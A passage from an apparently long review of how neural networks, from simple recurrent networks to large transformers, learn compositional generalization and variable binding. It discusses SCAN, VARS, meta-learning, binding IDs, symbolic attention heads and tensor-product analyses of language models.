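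At each word, the network had to predict what kind of word could come next. The researchers measured the share of its output activity that went to words of a wrong kind:

| Groups mixed in a sentence | Share of activity on wrong words |
|---|---|
| One (training sentences) | 6.1% |
| Two | 25.0% |
| Three | 27.3% |
| Four | 30.9% |

On mixed sentences, the networks made much the same errors as after a string of random words. They apparently relied mostly on the latest word and lost track of the sentence.

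Frank (2006), in *Learn more by training less*, objected that a network can do worse on new sentences and still generalize to some extent. He compared the real network with a hypothetical one that knows only which words follow which. If the hypothetical network puts a share $p$ of its activity on grammatical next words, and the real one puts a larger share $a$ there, the real network scores

$$\frac{a-p}{1-p}$$

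After "boy chases", for example, the next word must be a noun. If nouns follow verbs three-quarters of the time in training, $p$ is 0.75, and a network that puts 0.9 of its activity on nouns scores 0.6. When Frank repeated the experiment, the network scored above zero at every word in 61.7 percent of the test sentences with relative clauses. So simple recurrent networks generalize in this way, but not reliably.

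### A word learned on its own

More powerful recurrent networks had similar trouble with SCAN, a test introduced in Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). In SCAN, a network translates commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks were almost perfect when the commands were split randomly between training and testing. They did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences than those in training, or when it combined other words with one they had learned only in isolation. By contrast, a person who learns a new adjective, such as "daxy", can immediately use it in any number of sentences.

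Loula and colleagues' *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used a less demanding test, in which networks had to combine words they already knew from other phrases, as in "jump around right". The networks generalized considerably more often, but still not by consistent rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. It also cites an experiment in which Adam Liska and colleagues trained many recurrent networks, differing only in their random starting weights, on a task that required combining functions. A small number learned to combine the functions correctly. This fits Marcus's view that suitable weights exist but ordinary training seldom finds them. It also suggests that better training might find them more often.

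### Slots and binding matrices

In 2017, Bowers argued that deep networks needed symbolic additions for some tasks. Two years later, he and Ivan Vankov tested whether training could replace those additions. They trained ordinary networks to perform a main task and also output a symbolic description of the problem, in a format they called VARS (vector approach to representing symbols).

A VARS description has a fixed number of slots, and each slot has its own set of units for all the symbols. The description also has one binding matrix for each argument position, with a row and a column for every slot. A 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ of the first matrix means that the first argument of the symbol in slot $i$ is the symbol in slot $j$.

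Suppose there are four slots, with Mary in slot 2, John in slot 3, "loves" in slot 4 and nothing in slot 1. "John loves Mary" then has the matrices

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The fourth row corresponds to "loves". In $A_1$ it points to slot 3, so John is the lover, and in $A_2$ it points to slot 2, so Mary is the beloved. "Mary loves John" has the same symbols in the same slots, but $A_1$ and $A_2$ are swapped.

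The slots have no meaning of their own, so the description would mean the same if John moved to slot 1 and the matrices changed to match. During training, a program randomly assigns the symbols to slots in every example, and extra input units indicate which slot to use for each symbol. The network therefore trains on examples with John in every slot. It has to learn that the copies of a symbol in different slots are equivalent, whereas in Davis's model of reading the designer made the copies of a letter equivalent by connecting them in the same way.

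With $n$ slots, $d$ units per slot and $m$ argument positions, the description takes

$$nd+mn^2$$

output units. VARS can also represent two instances of "loves", by putting them in different slots, or nest one relation inside another, as in "George knows that John loves Mary". But every symbol in the description takes up a slot, so the number of slots limits how complex it can be.

### Two tests of VARS

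In the first simulation, Vankov and Bowers repeated the role-filler task that Kriete and colleagues had used for their gated memory. An LSTM had to store three words with their roles and then recall the word in one role. Ten fillers, three roles and six possible orders gave 6,000 sequences. Vankov and Bowers withheld from training the 600 sequences in which a particular filler had a particular role, and tested the network on those.

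The second simulation used pictures of three objects, one above another. Two of them shared either a colour or a shape, and the network had to identify whether the odd one out was at the top, middle or bottom. The 18,000 training pictures often contained green objects, but the odd one out was never green until the 3,600 test pictures, where it always was. The VARS target represented, for instance, that the middle object was different from the top and bottom ones.

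The researchers trained each version 100 times. The table gives the average accuracy on the withheld combinations:

| Network | Main task | VARS output |
|---|---|---|
| **Role-filler task** (chance 0.10) | | |
| LSTM | 0.30 | – |
| LSTM with VARS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| **Odd one out** (chance 0.33) | | |
| Convolutional network | 0.29 | – |
| VGG 16, pretrained on photographs | 0.24 | – |
| Convolutional network with VARS but no bindings | 0.34 | 1.00 |
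| Convolutional network with VARS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All the networks learned their training examples perfectly, so they differed only in how well they generalized. The two image networks without VARS scored below chance, probably because they had learned that green objects were never the answer. The LSTM with VARS was correct more often when describing the bindings than when answering the question about them, so its main output did not fully use what the network had encoded.

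In the first simulation, accuracy on the test set determined when training stopped, which is a weakness in the method. However, this applied to both versions, and the plain LSTM scored only 0.27 when trained for the maximum time. In the second simulation, every network trained for the same fixed time.

### Has the mechanism moved into the training signal?

The trained networks compute with ordinary units and learned weights. They have no synchronised firing, gates for particular roles or separate memory for symbols. The results show that, for these two tasks, a network can generalize to new combinations without such mechanisms.

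With VARS, the training program has to supply a correct symbolic description of every example. For "John loves Mary", someone must already know who loves whom and write it down as slots and bindings. VARS therefore moves the designer's work from the network's architecture to its training targets. This is useful for engineering, because the designer can leave the architecture alone. It helps much less in explaining how people come to think in symbols, since children are not given such descriptions. Vankov and Bowers use VARS only as a training method and decline to discuss whether it is psychologically plausible.

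The scores are also weaker evidence than they appear that symbolic structure caused the improvement. The version without bindings was meant to show that extra outputs alone do not help. But without bindings, the target listed only "top", "middle" and "bottom" in random slots, which gave no information about the picture. The bindings identified the odd object, so removing them removed the answer as well as the structure. A stricter control would have the network report the answer a second time in a scrambled format without predicates or arguments. If that also raised accuracy to 0.99, repeating the answer in scrambled form would explain the gain better than symbolic structure does.

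Other training methods give the network less explicit help. In 2018 David Barrett and colleagues trained networks to solve visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests and to identify the features that mattered for the answer. This improved generalization, but the networks still did very poorly on the hardest new combinations. In 2019 Felix Hill and colleagues changed only the wrong answer choices, selecting them so that the network had to use the relation to succeed. An ordinary network then generalized better in some conditions, even though its targets did not describe the relation. It still did poorly on values outside its training range.

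Vankov and Bowers do not claim that VARS is the best method or that their results rule out symbolic theories of the mind. They say that networks may fail on other kinds of new combination even with such training, and that language and analogy remain a serious challenge. Their tests were small. The first used ten fillers and three slots, and the second four symbols and four slots. Neither included a nested relation, two instances of one relation or a filler that was absent from training. A network that learns by practising every symbol in every slot would probably fail on a new symbol.

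### Learning to use new words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) addressed the problem of new words by training a standard transformer on a long series of small language-learning tasks, called episodes. They named this method, which gives the network no symbolic descriptions, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

An episode might show that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "dax fep" three red circles. The network then has to respond to "wif fep" with three green circles. A new, randomly generated grammar determines what the words mean in each episode, so the network has to learn how to work out the meanings from the examples in its input. It cannot succeed by storing the meanings in its weights. VARS prevents a similar shortcut by changing the slots from one example to the next.

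Lake and Baroni compared the network with people. Twenty-five participants studied 14 instructions in an invented language and then responded to ten new ones with rows of coloured circles. Another 29 guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. In the first task, 80.7 percent of responses followed the grammar exactly. When participants made mistakes, they often translated each word into exactly one circle, or kept the circles in word order when the grammar required a different order.

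This experiment is also relevant to Botvinick and Plaut's reply. People can use an unfamiliar word in new combinations after very few examples, at least when they have a lifetime of experience with language.

The network's weights stayed fixed during the test. The table shows results from the most systematic of ten training runs, with responses that the researchers sampled from the network's output probabilities:

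| Measure | People | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors with one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

When the network always gave its most probable response, it made no errors. It could also infer some rules that had not appeared in its training episodes.

The researchers then measured how well several models predicted people's individual responses. The scores are log-likelihoods, so a score closer to zero is better:

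| Model | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, with random lapses | −538.8 | – |
| Symbolic, with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| Transformer without meta-learning | −1,264.7 | – |
| MLC trained only to copy examples | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| MLC trained only on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC trained on both tasks together | −349.2 | −635.7 |

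Lake and Baroni included human-like errors in the training answers, at about the rate people make them, which makes MLC's match with human errors less impressive. A symbolic model with the same biases predicts the responses to the first task as well as MLC does. MLC has a clear advantage only in the task without examples, where it trained on some participants' responses and then predicted those of others. The symbolic model could not learn from the training responses.

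MLC also had an error rate below 1 percent on parts of SCAN and of COGS, a test that requires translating sentences into logical formulas. For these tests, the researchers created new episodes by swapping the meanings of words of the same type, so that "jump" might mean walking in one episode and looking in another. This nearly eliminated the failure on words learned in isolation. However, these parts of the tests contain only new words and new combinations of words, not new sentence structures.

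Lake and Baroni say their results successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The results do show that a standard network can behave systematically. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to know why minds are never unsystematic, and the copying version of MLC shows that this part of the challenge remains. It has the same architecture, but its training did not require it to combine words, and it predicted people's responses worse than a transformer without meta-learning did. Systematic behaviour therefore depends on the training episodes, which the designers generated from grammars they had written. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that MLC models adults' skills but not how adults acquire them.

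*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* applied meta-learning to a different task, in which networks inferred rules about coloured animals from a few examples. The networks correctly handled colour and animal combinations that were not in the examples. Like people, they did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed together, although nobody had trained them to imitate this pattern. This is better evidence of human-like learning than matching errors that were already in the training data.

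### Scale and variety

VARS and MLC both depend on specially designed training, but a larger network or more varied data might be enough on its own. Frank's 2006 experiments were an early test of both possibilities. He increased the vocabulary from 18 words to 42 while keeping the number of training sentences per pass the same. The larger vocabulary improved generalization, even though the networks were trained on a slightly smaller fraction of all possible sentences. This is probably because, with more words, memorizing what follows each one helps less and learning what nouns share with each other, and verbs with each other, helps more.

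Generalization improved up to about 40 recurrent units and then declined. Frank attributed the decline to overfitting, because the larger networks had enough adjustable weights to memorize the training sentences individually. He then gave the recurrent connections random weights and left them untrained. With 1,530 recurrent units and 42 words, this version handled 93.3 percent of the sentences with relative clauses correctly, compared with 84.2 percent for the best fully trained network. Its average scores were at least 0.96 out of 1, well above Frank's baseline. Larger size therefore helped as long as it did not make memorization easier, although the test sentences still used every word only in positions familiar from training.

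Ordinary text can also be varied enough for networks to learn some structure from it. In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained recurrent networks on text in four languages and tested whether the networks could predict if a verb should be singular or plural when other words separated it from its subject. The networks were nearly as accurate as people, even on grammatical but meaningless sentences, where familiar word associations could not help. More varied examples also helped the transformer in Webb and colleagues' experiments with written characters.

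Current language models have far more units than any of these networks and are trained on far more varied data. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* used puzzles to show that they still handle rules about a few elements much better than rules that relate many at once. So scale and variety together can produce reliable generalization for small structures but not for larger ones.

Scale and variety have grown together, so these results cannot show how much each contributed to the success. MLC separates them better, because its standard and copying versions have the same architecture but differ in what their episodes require. Only the standard version generalizes as people do. At least for small networks, then, it matters a great deal whether the training tasks reward combining familiar parts.

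The older kind of test is also difficult to run on large language models. Bowers and his colleagues could keep A out of first position because they controlled every training list. Nobody can be sure that a particular combination of words never occurred in the text used to train a commercial model. A correct answer might come from combining familiar parts or from having memorized something similar, and researchers cannot tell which from the answer alone. They can learn more by examining how the model represents the parts internally.

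## Transformers: binding mechanisms that are learned

Large language models are transformers that learn mostly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. Nobody gives them symbolic descriptions like the VARS targets, yet they can usually work out who loves whom. To find out how, researchers change a model's internal activity and see how its answers change.

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own learned weights, that carry information from one token's vector to another's. In a typical experiment, known as patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy part of the activity from the second run into the first, and check whether the first run's answer changes as they predicted.

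### A tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to name Bob's city. They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors for both members. For entity $e$ and attribute $a$ in pair $k$, the vectors are

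$$\mathbf{z}_e = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \mathbf{z}_a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Alice and France are tagged as the first pair, and Bob and Thailand as the second. To answer the question, the model searches for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the tags of the two countries should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags from 500 samples and made the swap in LLaMA 30B. The table gives the share of answers that still fitted the original prompt:

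| Change | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same size to both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Timing was the only plausible tag Holyoak and Hummel had found for independent binding. In a transformer, the tag is a vector, and the part of the code that represents France is the same whichever tag it carries. All the pairs can also be present at once without blending, because every word has its own vector.

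Every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used such tags, and the swaps worked better in larger models. The tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, accuracy on the capitals task was 88 percent with its own tags, 71 percent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 31 percent with random vectors (chance is 33 percent). But tags from a task with short biographies gave only 47 percent, and on one question-answering task the model used a different binding method. The tests used only two or three pairs at a time.

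### Longer lists

With so few pairs, a model can find the answer from a pair's position in the list, and later researchers concluded that models mainly did this. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that position is only part of the explanation.

Suppose the first prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the second prompt into the first. They did this at a layer where the model has worked out what to look up but has not yet retrieved it. The new answer then depends on what kind of information the model uses:

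| Mechanism | What the model looks up in the first prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism requires the model to have located "pie" before it retrieves it, because language models pass information only from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for Tim cannot contain information about tea, so the model cannot use tea to find Tim when later asked who loves tea. It therefore has to locate Tim in an earlier step and keep a pointer to him. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers repeated the test with "cod", a word missing from the first prompt, as the second prompt's answer. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval.

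When Gemma 2 2B was given lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined its answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and the model often picked a neighbouring group. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula. If the three mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for group $i$ is

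$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve around the position, wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms each favour a single group. The formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. These figures are for averages over 150 interventions, so they describe the model's typical behaviour better than its individual answers.

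The model therefore binds, but less uniformly than a computer program, which looks up the tenth item in a list as reliably as the first.

### A circuit for abstract rules

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 70B on the kind of pattern that Marcus had played to infants. Each problem contained two complete examples and one incomplete example, such as "sun hat sun", "pen cup pen" and "fox jar". These follow the rule ABA, so the answer is "fox". If the rule were ABB, the answer would be "jar". The words were arbitrary, so associations between them could not help. The model answered 95 percent of such problems correctly.

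The researchers found three groups of attention heads, which work one after another:

| Heads | Direction of attention | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads (early layers) | From the third word of each example to the earlier word that matches it | The last "sun" and the last "pen" are both A |
| Symbolic induction heads (middle layers) | From the end of the prompt to the third word of each example | The next item should be A |
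| Retrieval heads (late layers) | From the end of the prompt to the words of the incomplete example | A is "fox" |

To identify the first group, they compared prompts in which the same word ended an example but had a different role, as in "sun hat sun" and "hat sun sun". Copying a head's output from the second prompt to the first should turn an A into a B without changing the word. If $f$ and $f'$ are the model's scores for an answer before and after patching, the effect is

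$$s = \big(f'(y^*) - f'(y)\big) - \big(f(y^*) - f(y)\big)$$

where $y$ is the original answer and $y^*$ the predicted new one. Only a small share of heads had a large effect, and they were in the expected layers. Removing these heads, starting with the most influential, quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the least influential heads in the same layers did this only when almost none were left.

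The middle group of heads differs from the ordinary induction heads found in earlier research, which continue a repeated sequence by copying whatever followed the current token last time. Heads' scores on the measures of the two types were only weakly correlated (0.13).

This is good evidence that the model uses something like variables for this task. But the first two groups also kept some information about the particular words, so A was not a pure variable. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter, as people's does. The patching used only 20 prompts, and because the model had answered all of them correctly, the patching does not explain the errors.

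### Learning to follow variables

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) tracks a transformer with 37.8 million parameters as it learns to bind from scratch, whereas the studies above examined models that were already trained. The model read short programs and gave the value of one variable. For example, if the lines were a = 1, b = a, d = 2, e = d, c = b and f = e, the value of c would be 1, because c = b and b = a. The programs in the study had 16 such lines, with chains of one to four steps and other chains as distractors.

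The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12 percent of the time. It then learned to favor digits from the first or second line, where the answer often is, which raised its accuracy to 56 percent. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy exceeded 99.9 percent. Five further training runs went through the same phases. Another network did just as well on combinations of variable and number that the researchers had withheld from its training.

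The researchers then changed the number at the start of a chain and patched the resulting activity into the original run. In many programs, they could follow the number along the chain line by line, mostly through layers 6 to 9. One head handled both the second and the third step, which suggests that the network uses similar codes for different steps. The network also kept variable names and numbers in separate parts of the residual stream. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted in 92 percent of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87 percent.

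The early shortcut never disappeared. When the answer was in the first line, the network still tended to take it from that line, and its accuracy fell sharply if the program was much shorter or longer than those in training. When the answer came after the second line, accuracy stayed high even for chains of 13 steps.

The experiments don't fully explain that success. In four-step programs, the researchers could trace the number only as far as the second line of the chain. The network also has only 12 layers, so it cannot use a separate layer for each of 13 steps.

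### Tensor products in language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether Smolensky's tensor products describe the codes that large language models learn. They trained a separate program to approximate a model's vectors as

$$W\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i\Big) + \mathbf{b}$$

where $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ only rearrange and shift the result. They then put the approximations in place of the model's own vectors and checked whether it could still do its task.

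This worked for seven language models, and for small feedforward networks, recurrent networks and transformers trained to rearrange letters. The most detailed test ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and three ways of transforming sentences. Its accuracy on each task fell by less than 2.5 percentage points with the approximations.

The researchers could also edit single bindings. For "the spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "clever" as an adjective of the subject. If the edit works, the model responds as if the spy were clever. Across 31 kinds of edits, the model responded as intended 90 percent of the time.

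As with the earlier recurrent networks, a close fit alone would not show role-filler independence. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some combinations when training the program that makes the approximations. For example, the program was never trained on a sentence with "scientist" as the subject, but its approximations still worked for such sentences. This is good evidence of role-filler independence, because the approximations would have failed if the language model used an unrelated pattern for each combination.

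However, the close fit for GPT-OSS depended on roles that the researchers defined separately for each task. Simpler sets of roles did not fit as well. The researchers also had to assume that each token's vector contains bindings for all the tokens before it. The result describes what the vectors contain but doesn't explain how the layers compute them.

### A transformer that runs a symbolic program

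Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, took the opposite approach and built a transformer by hand. They started from production systems, a classic design for symbolic programs. A production system is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. When the symbols in a shared workspace meet a rule's condition, its action changes the workspace. The researchers defined a simple language for such rules and wrote compilers that translate any program in it into the weights of a transformer:

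| Production system | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Variables and values that describe a symbol | Parts of that symbol's vector |
| A rule | The connections of one layer |
| Checking the condition | Matching a query with keys |
| Carrying out the action | Adding the value vector that attention returns |

In one kind of task, the network must infer a template from a single example, such as one that turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", it should then produce "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The program that does this first labels each word with its place in the template. To write the next word, it sends a query for the label it needs, and attention copies the word with the matching label. It doesn't use the words' meanings, so it works equally well on strings of random symbols.

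The researchers proved that programs in this language can perform any computation that a Turing machine can. This shows that a type of transformer can run a symbolic program, but not that trained language models do so. The researchers set every weight themselves, so the proof does not show that training would produce these weights. Unlike in a standard transformer, each attention head selects a single position instead of blending several, and there are no feedforward layers between the attention layers.

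Smolensky and colleagues say they studied what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. Their construction is still a useful source of hypotheses about trained models. For example, it keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues found something similar in the network they trained.

### Is attention a dedicated mechanism?

Some of these results might only show that transformers have a binding mechanism built in. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, say that attention can be viewed as implementing the memory addressing central to symbolic computing. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network uses almost the same lookup, and its designers built it for binding. Transformers also have, by design, a separate vector for every token, which keeps the items apart before any learning.

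However, attention is not specific to symbols. Vision transformers use it to relate image patches. Before training, attention contains no roles, variables or rules, and the learned weights determine what counts as a match. Wu and colleagues accordingly describe their network as learning to bind without explicit architectural support.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by removing parts of the transformer. They trained small networks on the ABA and ABB rules with one complete example per problem. To measure whether a network represented the rule separately from the words, they added the average difference between the two rules to its internal activity. The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network then gave the answer that the other rule would give:

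| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate feedforward weights for each position | 100% |
| Identical weights for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| Learned comparison instead of the inner product | About 90% |
| Feedforward network without attention | 100% |

The amount and variety of training data made a much larger difference. The standard transformer's flip rate rose from near zero with 200 training examples to 100 percent with 100,000. With only 100 different words the rate was 5 percent, but training on ten rules instead of two raised it to 95 percent. Networks trained on few different words often solved the task another way first and developed the symbolic solution only after much longer training.

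The most interesting test resembles the one Botvinick and Plaut's model failed. During training, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so the B words never came first. The test reversed these roles. Networks trained on 100 words failed, while those trained on 10,000 words made no errors, with or without attention.

Marcus's argument about the training space suggests a reason. The network without attention represents every word as a pattern over the same 64 units, so the connections for a given position learn from thousands of words. When a word is new to that position, those earlier words have probably covered all of its features.

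So attention is not necessary for this task. But the network without attention still represented a word by the same vector in every position, apart from an added position code, and this sharing is important. Its inputs were also only five words long. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer, and it would need more weights for each additional position, whereas attention uses the same weights for all positions. How it carries out the rule is still unknown.

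The study only partly replicates Yang and colleagues' findings. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but not symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the last position until the right word was in the part of the vector that produces the output. Li and Webb suspect that the other heads require a greater variety of rules.

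### What the learned mechanisms imply about minds

Griffiths and colleagues argue that the abilities to combine familiar parts, produce new structures and learn quickly from few examples are no longer good evidence that human thinking consists of symbolic operations. Neural networks now have these abilities too. For example, about 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. The researchers still consider symbolic systems useful for describing the problems that minds solve.

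The main difficulty with this argument is that the networks may have these abilities because they have learned to process symbols. Yang and colleagues say that their circuit partly vindicates the old claim that human-like thought needs some kind of symbol processing, whether innate or learned. Because networks develop symbolic structure on their own, McCoy and colleagues likewise conclude that it is important for intelligence.

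The two positions are closer than they appear, and Webb and McCoy have co-written papers on both sides. Griffiths and colleagues explicitly allow that networks might work by implementing symbolic systems, and call for more research on the mechanisms. The remaining dispute is over how closely a learned mechanism must resemble a symbol system to count as one. Variables that keep traces of particular words, and lookups that become unreliable in the middle of a list, are only approximately symbolic.

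Both sides also accept that networks differ from people. Smolensky and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even the best networks did not generalize to new combinations as robustly as people do. Griffiths and colleagues point out that language models train on trillions of tokens, while a person learns a language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words. Much of the training text also comes from symbolic systems such as language, mathematics and code. The models may therefore have learned to process symbols partly because people had already put their thoughts into symbols.

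### Where binding still fails

GPT-OSS scored above 96 percent on arithmetic, on predicting the output of computer code and on two of the three sentence tasks, but only 76 percent on syllogisms. It is a small model, and stronger ones may well do better. But the companies that make the most capable models keep the weights private and do not fully describe how they build the models. Outside researchers therefore cannot repeat these experiments on them, and cannot tell from the models' abilities alone whether they bind with learned circuits or with mechanisms that the developers added.

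When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the items in a list, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first item. This may help explain why language models tend to overlook facts in the middle of long documents.

Griffiths and colleagues report that models sometimes attach a property to the wrong object on visual tasks. Models also have trouble with combinations that are rare or involve many attributes. People make mistakes too, and models and people did about equally well at judging whether a generated picture matched its description.

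Images are probably harder because the objects in them, unlike the words in a sentence, are not already separate when they reach the model.
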